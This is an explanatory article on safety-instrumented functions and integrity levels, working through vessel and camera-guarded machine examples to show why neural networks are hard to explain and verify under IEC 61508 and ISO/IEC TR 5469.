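# Why neural networks are hard to explain and verify in high-reliability safety functions

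## What a safety-instrumented function is and how reliable it must be

A safety-instrumented function (SIF) is an automatic protective action in a plant or machine, such as closing a valve before the pressure in a vessel gets high enough to burst it. A sensor takes a measurement, a logic solver (usually an industrial computer built for safety work) uses it to determine whether action is needed, and a final element, such as a valve or a circuit breaker, carries out the action. A safety-instrumented system (SIS) is the equipment that carries out one or more of these functions. Both terms come from the process industry, which includes refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms. Railways and machine builders use much the same equipment under other names.

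In a process plant, an ordinary control system keeps the pressure where it should be, and the SIF has to act only when that system fails or meets a disturbance too big for it, an event engineers call a demand. Years can pass between demands, and a valve that has seized open looks like a working one until somebody tests it or a demand comes. Much of the engineers' work therefore involves probabilities that nobody can observe directly, and they are wary of using anything in a SIF if they cannot predict its behaviour. At present they worry most about neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition.

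### From the sensor to the valve

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a typical function. A pressure transmitter on a tank sends its reading to the logic solver, which compares it with a fixed "high high" limit. This limit is set above a "high" limit that only triggers an alarm. If the reading passes the "high high" limit, the logic solver commands a small electrically operated valve to change position, often by switching a signal off. This causes the large shutdown valve to close.

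The only decision this function makes is whether a reading has passed a limit. An engineer can write that comparison in one line, another engineer can read it, and a technician can check it with a few readings on either side of the limit. The specification also sets a time limit, because a valve that closes too late is useless. In an example from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a high-pressure trip must happen within 500 milliseconds.

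The valve closes when the signal is switched off, so a power failure or a broken wire also closes it. Without the signal, a spring shuts the valve and the plant ends up in its safe state, the condition in which it can do no harm. Engineers call this fail-safe design. Its drawback is the spurious trip, in which the safety function acts when there is no danger. In a process plant, a spurious trip mostly costs money, although stopping and restarting a large facility also carries some risk. Spurious trips can be worse in other systems. An airbag that goes off during normal driving may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight. In the two examples below, stopping is safe.

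### The four safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission govern most of this work. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants, where owners and engineering firms use it to build systems from certified products. Machinery, railways, cars and nuclear plants have their own related standards. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* puts the next edition's release in early 2027.

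The standards sort SIFs by required reliability into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level has two numerical ranges. One is for functions that are needed no more than about once a year, and it covers the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when it is needed. The other is for functions that are needed more often or run continuously as part of normal operation, and it covers the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

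| Level | PFD (rare demands) | Failures allowed on demand | PFH (frequent or continuous demands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fewer than 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fewer than 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A PFH of 10⁻⁶ means one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. Equipment that fails more than once in ten demands does not qualify as a SIF, and Lundteigen regards a claim of better than one failure in 100,000 demands as unrealistic. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*, SIL 2 is typical in practice for shutting down a process, while SIL 3 applies to the last line of defence, such as protecting a pipeline against overpressure. They give SIL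 3 as the highest level in use for machinery and for process plant functions that are rarely called on. Railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4.

PFD is an average over time, and it is worth seeing where it comes from. Right after a successful test, a valve almost certainly works. From then on the chance that it has failed unnoticed grows steadily, until the next test brings it back to nearly zero. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, averages this rising chance over the interval between tests. For a single device the result is approximately

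PFD ≈ λτ / 2

where λ is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that the device's own diagnostics miss, and τ is the number of hours between tests.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists failure rates for a pressure-protection function of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for the transmitter, 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve assembly, and about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ for the logic solver's three modules combined. With a test once a year (8,760 hours), the simple formula gives PFDs of roughly 0.0022 for the transmitter, 0.0092 for the valve and 0.00008 for the logic solver. PFDs this small can simply be added, so the whole function has a PFD of about 0.0115, which is only SIL 1. The valve accounts for four fifths of that total and the logic solver for less than one per cent.

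### The vessel and its budget

How low the PFD has to go depends on what the SIF protects. Take a pressure vessel in which the pressure climbs to a dangerous height 0.1 times a year, once every ten years on average. Suppose that the owner will tolerate a burst 5 times in 100,000 years, a frequency of 0.00005 a year. (The numbers are for illustration, but they are not odd ones: Lundteigen reports that offshore operators often accept the loss of a main safety function no more than once in 10,000 years, and set the limit for individual hazardous events about ten times lower.) If only the SIF stands between the demand and the burst, then

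0.1 × PFD ≤ 0.00005, so PFD ≤ 0.0005.

The function may fail in at most one demand out of 2,000, which puts it in the SIL 3 band. Lundteigen gets the same factor of 2,000 in a tank example with different frequencies. She also shows the usual way to ease the requirement on the SIF, which is to divide the risk reduction between two protections. A SIF that fails at most once in 100 demands and an independent protection of another type that fails at most once in 20 together give the same reduction. Process plants mostly do this, so SIL 3 functions are rare in them. The vessel here has no second protection, so the SIF must provide the whole reduction.

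A function with one transmitter, one logic solver and one valve misses the target by a factor of more than twenty. The standard remedy is duplication. If two valves are in the line and either can stop the flow, the pair fails only when both valves fail at once, and the formula for its PFD becomes (λτ)²/3, which gives a far smaller number. Lundteigen calculates a PFD of 0.000745 for a complete function with three sensors (any two suffice), one logic solver and two valves. Her text calls this SIL 2, but it is SIL 3 by her own table. That PFD is still too high for the vessel, which needs 0.0005, because each SIL covers a factor of ten and a function can be in the right band without meeting the specific target.

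Designers divide the permitted PFD among the parts. If the logic solver gets 15% of the vessel's 0.0005, its share is 0.000075, or one failure in about 13,300 demands. Ordinary safety controllers can meet that. Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS Safety Data* rates a single controller at 6.40 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous undetected failures an hour, which gives a PFD of about 0.00003 with yearly tests. The three modules in the 61508 Association's example, at 0.00008, would slightly exceed this share and need more frequent tests.

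Watching the vessel is not a practical way to confirm such a figure, because at one demand every ten years, 13,300 demands would take 133,000 years. The figure is instead based on failure rates from many similar devices and an argument that the design contains no important mistakes. Anything that replaced the comparison inside the logic solver, including a neural network, would have to stay within the same 0.000075, and showing this by testing alone would take a very large number of tests.

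### The camera and the machine

Comparing a pressure with a limit doesn't require a neural network, but there is a reason to use one when no single measurement shows what the SIF must detect. The second example is an illustrative machine with a moving arm, an overhead camera, and a SIF that stops the arm when a person comes near.

The logic solver now receives a picture, and no simple threshold can reliably detect a person in it. Average brightness changes when someone switches on a lamp. A rule that reacts to any change in the picture will stop the machine for a forklift or a shadow, and will miss a worker who has been kneeling in the same spot for five minutes. People also vary in size, clothing and posture, and part of the body may be out of view. Machine builders can instead put a row of light beams across the entrance, which requires only a simple threshold (beam broken or not), but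 then every pallet that passes through stops the machine as well. A network trained on pictures of people may be able to tell a worker from a pallet.

People may come near such a machine many times a day, so the relevant measure is PFH. Suppose the risk analysis leads to a SIL 2 requirement, meaning less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If someone approaches ten times an hour, the SIF must miss fewer than one person in ten million approaches, and the network can contribute only part of that failure rate.

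*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares numbers like these with the accuracy of image classifiers. The best classifiers it cites score about 99% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so they get about one picture in a hundred wrong even with five guesses per picture. The comparison is loose, because sorting photographs into many categories is harder than finding a person, and a camera takes many pictures during one approach, so a single bad frame need not matter. But these differences would have to make up for a 100,000-fold gap. The extra pictures also help less than their number suggests, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a network that misses a person in one may well miss the same person in the next.

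### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. A colour picture of 640 by 480 points enters it as 921,600 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, for example replacing a negative total with zero:

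output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a score for "person present". The machine stops if the score exceeds a threshold of, say, 0.5. This score has no physical meaning, whereas the limit on the vessel applies to a pressure that anyone can check with a gauge.

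An image network commonly has millions of weights, and no engineer chooses them. They start as random numbers. People collect pictures and label each one "person" or "no person". A training program runs a picture through the network, compares the score with the label, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) shows the steps around training: preparing the data, holding some of it back for checking and testing, installing the trained network, monitoring it in service, and retraining it if its performance slips.

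The weights therefore reflect whatever reduced the error on the training pictures. If nearly every person in them wore an orange vest, the colour orange might account for much of the score, and the network could do very well on similar pictures but badly on a visitor in a grey coat. Myklebust and colleagues call this an indirect implementation of the specification, since the engineers wanted the network to stop for a person but supplied only examples.

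### Random and systematic failure

The failure rates in the vessel calculation cover only what IEC 61511 calls random hardware failures, which happen as metal corrodes, springs weaken and electronics wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular device will fail this way, but the average rate over many devices is steady enough to measure. A systematic failure comes from a fault already present in the specification, design, software or installation. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, until someone removes the fault.

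Lundteigen gives the example of a smoke detector that works perfectly but never detects smoke because it is the wrong type or in the wrong place. She also describes two shutdown valves whose actuators, the parts that move them, are both too small. Neither valve closes when a demand occurs, so the second valve, which greatly improved the calculated reliability above, adds no protection.

Manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their published failure rates because they cannot foresee how customers will install and use the product. Yet Lundteigen expects these faults to contribute more than random ones to failures in service. A calculated PFD is therefore incomplete, and the standards do not rely on it alone. IEC 61508 sets a minimum amount of redundancy for each SIL, however low the calculated PFD is, and it is stricter with devices whose failure modes are not fully known, which normally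 include anything containing software.

The standards prescribe methods of work to prevent systematic failure. This approach grew out of a dispute over programmable controllers. Until the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from relays, electrically operated switches whose wiring anyone could trace. When programmable controllers appeared, many specialists objected that software was less transparent and harder to verify, and that its faults could stay hidden for years until a particular condition triggered them. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, came out of efforts to use these controllers safely.

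In Lundteigen's account, the standard's tables grade each technique by SIL, from "recommended" up to "mandatory". Automatic checking of a program's text for error-prone constructions is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but has no particular recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2. At every level, the standard recommends avoiding features that make a program hard to verify, such as routines that call themselves. Products can be more restrictive. For example, one ABB controller does not allow loops in safety applications written in its text-based language. Independent assessors examine the work before the plant starts up.

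A network's wrong output is a systematic failure. The weights are fixed after training, so the same picture put through the same arithmetic always gets the same score. The computer running the network can still fail randomly, and its maker can give a rate for those failures. But if the network scores a kneeling worker in a grey coat as "no person", nothing has worn out or broken. It will make the same error on the same picture tomorrow, and so will an identical network in another machine. Voting among three copies won't catch the error because all three will make it.

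However, workers in grey coats turn up at irregular times, so the misses might look random in the machine's records. Similarly, maintenance crews often repair a systematic fault in conventional equipment without finding its cause, and the fault comes back. Lundteigen accepts that this makes such faults random enough to count in a failure rate. The same reasoning could justify a failure rate for a network, but that rate would apply only to the mix of people, clothing and lighting at one machine, and would change with that mix.

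The prescribed methods suit neural networks poorly because they are meant for programs that people write line by line and others can read. The code that runs a network is short and an assessor can review it, but it only multiplies and adds. The network's ability to distinguish a person from a pallet lies in its weights, and an assessor cannot apply a ban on loops or a check for error-prone constructions to those. Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety functions at all.

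### Robustness with and without a range check

Engineers also require a SIF to be robust, meaning that it keeps giving the correct output when something disturbs its input or conditions change. For the vessel, they can specify the extremes of temperature, humidity and electrical interference that the equipment will meet, and the range of valid signals. Many transmitters report pressure as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. A broken wire gives zero, which is outside the range, and a transmitter that detects a fault in itself can send an out-of-range value. In either case, the logic solver only has to detect that the signal is invalid and put the plant into its safe state, without working out the actual pressure.

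This check misses some failures. A transmitter stuck at 12 milliamperes still sends a valid signal, which is dangerous if the true pressure is rising. Designers deal with this by comparing several transmitters and testing them regularly. They can do so because a pressure reading can be wrong in only a few ways: it can be absent, too high, too low or late.

An image has no such range check, because every pixel value from 0 to 255 is valid. Simple diagnostics can detect a dead camera or a frozen picture, but not a picture that the network will misjudge. Goldman and Tsotsos count more than 10^6,000,000 possible colour images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Most are meaningless noise, but even a cautious lower estimate of those that a camera could take is 10^400. The picture of the worker in the grey coat is one of these. It is unlike the pictures the network was trained and tested on, yet every value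 in it is valid. The network still produces a score for it, and nothing forces the machine into its safe state.

### Explanation, verification and validation

Three words recur in arguments about networks in safety functions, and people often run them together. Verification means showing that a component meets its specification. In software for a SIS it happens at each step of development, where engineers compare what they have produced with what the previous step called for. Validation asks whether the finished function does the job it is there for. The misplaced smoke detector would pass verification if the drawings put it in the wrong place, and it would fail validation as soon as someone lit a test fire. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for something else, a check on held-back data during training. In what follows the word has its safety meaning.)

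An explanation is an account of why a particular output occurred that lets engineers predict when it will recur and remove its cause. Safety engineers have long used root cause analysis to find such explanations. For the two valves that stayed open, the analysis concludes that the actuators were too small, so the owner knows which other valves to worry about and what to buy. For the missed worker, engineers can print out every multiplication that led to the score. The printout would be complete and correct, but they could not tell from it which other workers the network will miss or which weights to change.

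Verifying a neural network is difficult from the start because it requires a specification to check the network against. "Close the valve above this pressure" is a specification, but "stop for a person" becomes one only if someone can define a person in terms of the network's numerical inputs. With such a definition, there would be little need to train a network. According to Lundteigen, the training data imply the specification, which makes it vaguer than that of a conventional safety system. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, requires exact definitions of both the property and the set.

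Explanation can also succeed without verification, and vice versa. In principle, someone could show that a network misses fewer than one person in ten million without being able to explain a single miss, just as Rockwell Automation can state a failure rate for its controller without knowing which component will fail next. A convincing explanation of one miss does not set an upper limit on the number of misses from other causes.

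## The case for keeping neural networks out of safety functions

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, includes a table that grades design techniques by SIL. The 2010 edition grades artificial intelligence "not recommended" at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. This row supports keeping neural networks out of SIFs, but less strongly than it appears to. The better argument is that several methods in the other rows need something that a trained network doesn't have.

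### The row on artificial intelligence

The row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It appears in a table on software architecture, between graceful degradation (giving up some functions to keep others running) and dynamic reconfiguration (rearranging a system while it runs). Taken literally, it covers programs that use AI to compensate for a fault, for example by estimating the pressure in a vessel from temperature and flow after the pressure transmitter has failed. A network that detects people in camera images isn't correcting a fault, so on this reading the row doesn't cover it.

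Published readings of the row tend to be broader. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2018 blog post by one of the chip maker's engineers, treats it as guidance on AI in general. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) conclude in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* that the standard "practically" forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Lundteigen sees no room for AI in any safety function under the 2010 edition. This goes further than the row, which contains no objection at SIL 1.

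Yet "not recommended" is not a formal ban. Lundteigen explains the grade as strong advice against a technique, and a designer who uses the technique anyway should justify it. Omron, which makes industrial controllers, explains it to its customers in much the same way. Both describe the tables for hardware, but the software tables use the same grades. A manufacturer may therefore use a neural network in a SIL 3 function, but should document its reasons.

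An assessor will have trouble judging those reasons. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI. The manufacturer therefore cannot know beforehand what would satisfy the assessor, and a company that needs a certificate before it can sell a product may well treat that uncertainty as a ban.

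Another objection is that the row is out of date. It predates the networks that now dominate image recognition, and its term "artificial intelligence" covers very different programs. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that engineers can mostly use standard methods to check symbolic AI, which reasons with written rules, but not machine learning. Read literally, the row discourages using a readable set of rules to correct faults but does not cover a network that decides whether to stop a machine.

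The standard's committee is reviewing the row for future editions, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But some such rows are more recent than 2010. The railway software standard has one for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", and a 2026 draft amendment, iTeh's *Railway Applications*, would add guidance on using AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

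### What the prescribed methods need

Deleting the row would leave the rest of Part 3 in place. Sovrano and Masetti list properties that AI may make harder to achieve, including correctness against the specification, understandability, predictable behaviour and a design that engineers can verify and test. The other techniques in the tables are meant to achieve these properties.

An annex of TR 5469 comments on how each of the techniques applies to AI. Its most common comment is "applicable", but the annex covers only those parts of an AI system for which existing standards suffice. These can include the general-purpose code that does the multiplying and adding. For the trained models, the comments on several techniques change to "very difficult".

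Verifying a safety function starts with a complete specification, which requires someone to state the right output for every input in advance. The vessel has such a specification, but the camera's network has only its training data. TR 5469 illustrates the difficulty with the task of detecting every pedestrian on a road, which would require defining all the forms a pedestrian may take, such as a person in a wheelchair.

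Engineers can avoid having to define a person by giving the network a task that is easier to specify. In a warehouse robot that TR 5469 describes, the network only estimates the distance to each point in the picture, and an ordinary program then checks whether anything is too close. The specification can then require each distance to be right to within a stated tolerance, and existing standards for safety sensors contain requirements of that kind. The engineers still have to show that the network gets the distances right in pictures unlike those it was trained on.

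Traceability means linking each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This is possible only if the requirements and the code can be divided into separate pieces. In the vessel's logic solver, a particular line implements the requirement to treat a current below 4 milliamperes as a fault, but no particular weight in the camera's network deals with kneeling workers. Developers can check that the training set contains kneeling workers, and TR 5469 recommends checking the data against each identified hazard in this way. But this links the requirement only to the data, and nothing guarantees that training on those pictures has produced the intended behaviour.

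Code review depends on a reader who knows what a line should do and can see when it does something else, such as using "less than" where the specification needs "greater than". Reviewers can't spot a harmful weight in a neural network this way, because it looks like any other number. They can usefully check the training labels instead, since wrong labels are a major cause of errors in learning. In one example in TR 5469, two people independently label every picture and a third relabels a random tenth. This catches a picture of a worker mislabelled "no person", but doesn't reveal that a kind of worker is missing from the pictures.

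Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. The standard lists coverage of every entry point, then every statement, every branch and finally every condition within each decision. The vessel's comparison has one branch, so one reading on each side of the limit covers it completely. Those two readings are also informative, because the program treats all pressures above the limit alike. TR 5469 explains that structural tests work well in ordinary software because the structure of the program partly matches the structure of the problem.

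Most networks have no such correspondence, and typically no branching statements either. Processing a single picture, even a plain grey one, uses every multiplication and addition, so one test can achieve full statement coverage and reveal almost nothing. A tester could count each unit's two states, zero and positive, as branches, but just 100 units would have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. None of these need correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, such as a kneeling person or a grey coat.

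Static analysis, the automatic checking of a program's text, looks for faults such as a variable that is used before it has a value. It can also calculate the longest time the program will take, which works well for networks of the kind described here because they perform the same number of operations on every picture. But a network's code can pass the analysis even if the network fails to detect kneeling workers, because that failure involves no invalid operation.

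Finally, engineers must analyse the impact of every change, so they need to be able to tell what it will affect. Raising the vessel's pressure limit changes one number in one comparison, but if the developers of the camera system add several thousand pictures of kneeling workers and retrain the network, any of its weights may change. TR 5469 warns that data added to deal with one risk also affect the measures against other risks, so the new network may detect the kneeling worker but miss someone whom the old one detected. The developers can rerun all their old tests, but they cannot narrow down which other cases to check.

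The remaining option is to test the network from the outside, which TR 5469 counts as applicable. Ladkin regards this as the central issue. The techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical evaluation is possible in theory but controversial for safety software.

These methods are only a means to an end. A program could fail every one of these checks and still never miss a person, and other methods might one day give the same assurance. The case for exclusion requires only that nobody has yet shown, at the required level, that a substitute finds the faults that review and coverage find in ordinary code.

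### The argument from simplicity

Analog Devices gives excessive complexity as one of the main objections to AI, and cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's view that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A review that finds no faults is therefore stronger evidence for simple software than for complicated software. If three engineers read the vessel's one-line comparison and find nothing wrong, there is very probably nothing wrong, but if they study a network for a month and find nothing, it may still have a fault they were unable to see.

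According to the IET, adding AI makes the whole system more complex and can harm its integrity, especially when somebody modifies the system during development or in service. Plants run for decades, and the people who change a function are often not the ones who designed it.

The Analog Devices post adds that non-determinism is hard to accept in safety work. This objection is weaker, because a network with fixed weights is deterministic, as the previous section showed. TR 5469 also says that the underlying algorithm is deterministic. The network's outputs seem unpredictable because the only way to find out what it will do with a new picture is to run it.

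One objection to the argument from simplicity is that functional safety gave up strict simplicity when it accepted programmable controllers. In return, IEC 61508 requires extra redundancy for such devices, under rules that Lundteigen reproduces. For example, suppose 75% of a device's failures are either safe or caught by its own diagnostics. If the device is simple and well understood, it may be used alone in a SIL 2 function. If it is complex, it may be used alone only up to SIL 1, and SIL 2 requires two.

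The standard already has a way of admitting complex parts, which relies on a second device in case the first one breaks. This does little for a neural network, because two copies of a network make the same mistakes. Engineers could trust complex controllers because the safety program running on them stayed short and readable, but in the camera, the decision is made by a network that nobody can read.

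Designers also have to weigh simplicity against how well a safety function does its job. The light beams across the machine's entrance are simpler than any neural network, but if they trip spuriously dozens of times a day, the owner loses production and has a motive to bypass them, which would remove the protection.

### Who has to prove what

The two sides can agree on the points so far and still disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Those who favour exclusion place the burden of proof on whoever introduces the component. The IET says this is already the position in Britain, where the enforcing authorities expect the supplier to demonstrate that a system is safe. Suppliers of established technology normally do this by conforming to standards. Where no suitable standard exists, they can argue from first principles, and the IET recommends a precautionary approach if there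 is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe.

Under this rule, it is not enough that nobody has seen a network fail. A network that misses one person in 10,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of getting through 10,000 independent approaches without a miss, yet the machine with the camera requires fewer than one miss in ten million. Wrongly admitting a bad network is also worse than wrongly keeping out a good one, which usually means slower production or a fence. A bad network can kill somebody, and every machine with a copy of it shares the fault.

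However, suppliers must be able to meet this burden, or it amounts to a ban. Engineers faced the same demand with programmable controllers in the 1980s and met it by developing the methods now in IEC 61508. The IET describes a gap between AI and conventional good practice, which suppliers will need to close with "alternative safety arguments", but it does not conclude that networks should be kept out. The history supports patience more than permanent exclusion, but the comparison is limited because the methods that made controllers acceptable rely on people being able to read the program.

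### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

Support for caution also comes from cybersecurity. On 3 December 2025, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.

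The statement most relevant to SIFs, under "Reliability" in a table of risks, is that "AI such as LLMs" (large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings, and that it can "hallucinate", meaning that it produces plausible but false information.

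It is not clear how widely this applies. Hallucination in that sense is mainly a problem of language models, and so is the randomness that developers usually build into them, which can produce different answers to the same question. The camera's network generates no text and has no randomness. The first reason still applies to it, but there the agencies write only that AI "may not be" reliable enough. Elsewhere in the document, they describe small predictive models that already run on some industrial controllers, and they list maintaining a known safe state as one of these models' tasks. Their broadest definition of AI even includes some conventional safety-instrumented systems.

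Other passages apply more directly to networks in general. The agencies tell plant owners to consider whether an established capability meets the need before they turn to AI, and warn that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards of critical infrastructure. They also want a human in the loop where AI controls equipment. That is sensible for a maintenance recommendation, but a person cannot review an action that must happen within 500 milliseconds, so the advice is another reason not to use AI in a fast SIF.

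The guidance is voluntary and contains no new measurements of how often any model fails, so its weight rests on the judgment of the agencies behind it. They advise against using language models in safety functions almost without qualification, while for a neural network that processes camera images, they prefer conventional equipment where it is adequate.

### When no conventional function can do the job

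Exclusion is hardest to defend where conventional equipment can't do the job. Sovrano and Masetti list applications that they believe the standard has held back, including detecting anomalies in nuclear plants, switching the heaters that keep railway points free of ice, and predicting nuisance alarms in chemical plants. Their concern is mainly energy and sustainability, and most of these examples do little to weaken the case for exclusion, because a network can predict alarms or save heating energy from outside the safety instrumented function (SIF) while a conventional function provides the protection.

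Ladkin describes a more difficult case. In flight experiments in the early 2000s, NASA used a neural network in a modified F-15 fighter, partly so that the pilot could keep flying with the usual controls after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Engineers would struggle to write a rule for every possible kind of damage, so the case shows why someone might want a component that adapts. However, the network was part of the flight controls, not a SIF, and the experiments took place over nearly empty desert with a pilot on board.

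Suppose that a network on the illustrative machine misses one person in 1,000, which is 10,000 times worse than SIL 2 allows. It would still stop the machine for the other 999. If light beams are impractical, a machine without the network would stop for none of the 1,000. Keeping the network out because it falls short of SIL 2 would then leave the workers in more danger.

Defenders of exclusion would argue that there are other options besides a poor detector and no detector. TR 5469 repeats the order of priority that safety engineers use: make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. If no trustworthy device can detect a person, the owner should fence the machine off or slow the arm until it can't injure anyone. The owner could still add the network as an extra, provided that the safety calculation assumes no risk reduction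 from it. That still carries some risk, because people come to depend on what usually works, and the agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

This answer works for a factory machine that can be fenced off. It is much less convincing for a vehicle on a public road, because the vehicle shares the road with pedestrians and no simple threshold on a sensor reading identifies them all. Strictly excluding neural networks from safety functions then means giving up either the automatic protection or the vehicle's automation, and whether that is reasonable depends on how dangerous the human driver is.

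## The case for admitting neural networks under conditions

People who would admit neural networks into safety functions can concede most of the objections to these networks. Nobody can review a network's weights like a program, and coverage figures are of little help in assessing it. But a safety instrumented function has to meet a limit on dangerous failures, and code review is only one way of showing that it does. If developers can show this another way for one network doing one job in one place, advocates see no reason to reject the network because of how it works inside.

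Proponents can argue that a neural network should be admitted because its developers have shown that the network itself fails rarely enough. Or they can argue that a conventional device provides the reliability, so the network only has to be useful alongside it.

### A network on its own evidence

Nobody measures how often the vessel's one-line program fails because of a design mistake. Instead, IEC 61508 grades software from 1 to 4 on what it calls systematic capability, which depends on the methods the developers used. Experts judged which methods are good enough for each grade. The same experts could agree on a list of methods for neural networks, and it seems unfair to require a measured failure rate for a network when ordinary software never needed one.

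TR 5469 refers to a "robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures in software without AI, but a list of methods for networks would have much less experience behind it. This weakens the comparison and is a good reason to ask for more direct evidence from a network, at least for some years, but it doesn't justify ignoring that evidence once it is available.

Advocates can also choose an application that makes the network's task easier. The camera over the illustrative machine never moves, and the floor below it hardly changes. The owner can fix the lighting, require everyone to wear an orange vest, and stop the machine when a lamp fails. Such rules define the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the network is meant to work, and each rule reduces the range of pictures the network must judge correctly. TR 5469 suggests that developers remedy a vague specification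 by writing an extremely detailed one, covering the whole environment with training data, or doing both. Both remedies are far easier to apply to one factory floor than to a public road.

Stopping is safe here, so the developers can also accept more spurious trips in order to miss fewer people. If they lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, the machine will stop for anything that looks even slightly like a person, including some of the people it used to miss. The extra stops will reduce production, and the machine will still miss the kneeling worker in the grey coat if the network gives him a score of 0.01.

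### A network beside a conventional device

Suppose instead that the owner fits a laser scanner of an established type, which stops the arm when anything comes within one metre. The camera's network slows the arm when it detects a person within five metres. If one metre is enough distance for the arm to stop from full speed, the scanner can meet the SIL 2 requirement on its own, and if the network misses a person, the only consequence is an abrupt stop. Pallets can pass two metres away without stopping the arm.

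Most defenders of exclusion could accept this arrangement, since the safety calculation assumes nothing about the network. The disagreement returns when the owner wants the calculation to count a reduction in demands due to the network. In the vessel example, demands come 0.1 times a year and the SIF needs a PFD of 0.0005. Suppose a network controlling the pressure halves the demands to 0.05 a year. The permitted PFD doubles to 0.001, and the owner can buy a cheaper SIF. But if the network later performs badly in some conditions and demands rise to 0.4 a year, the cheaper SIF allows 0.0004 bursts a year, eight times the tolerable frequency.

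A person could serve as the second layer, but TR 5469 warns that this sometimes adds risk. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because he does not understand why it is driving so carefully.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts such cases along two axes. ISO and IEC published it in January 2024 as a technical report, so it describes methods but does not impose requirements. It is intended to help developers use AI in safety functions, and it acknowledges that some standards explicitly forbid this.

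The usage level depends on where the AI is and whether it can make decisions. The examples in the table are based on the machine with the camera.

| Usage level | Place and role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make the function's decision automatically | The network decides whether to stop the arm |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, but unable to make that decision | A network reports that the camera's lens is getting dirty |
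| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A learning program picks the stopping distance that ordinary code later applies |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automatic decision possible | A network sorts test pictures for human reviewers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The network slows the arm before the scanner has to stop it |
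| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network on another computer counts visitors |

The boundaries between levels require some judgment. A dirty-lens warning helps only a little if technicians clean the lens every morning, but the function may depend on it if they don't, and TR 5469 notes that the evaluation can change accordingly. Level C includes AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system. It also includes AI that adds risk reduction, as long as its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The network controlling the vessel's pressure fits Level C while the SIF keeps its PFD of 0.0005. If the owner relaxes the SIF's PFD requirement because of the network, a failure of the network becomes critical, and Level C no longer seems appropriate.

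The other axis is the technology class. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the development and review, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no sufficient methods are known.

Developers follow the existing standards for Class I at every usage level. They also do so for all three classes at Level D, because the separation provides the protection. According to TR 5469, no adequate set of properties and methods was known for Class III at the other levels "at the time of publication". For Class II at Levels A1 to C, every entry is "appropriate set of requirements". TR 5469 does not specify these extra requirements, so developers have to work them out from the existing standards and the research it reviews.

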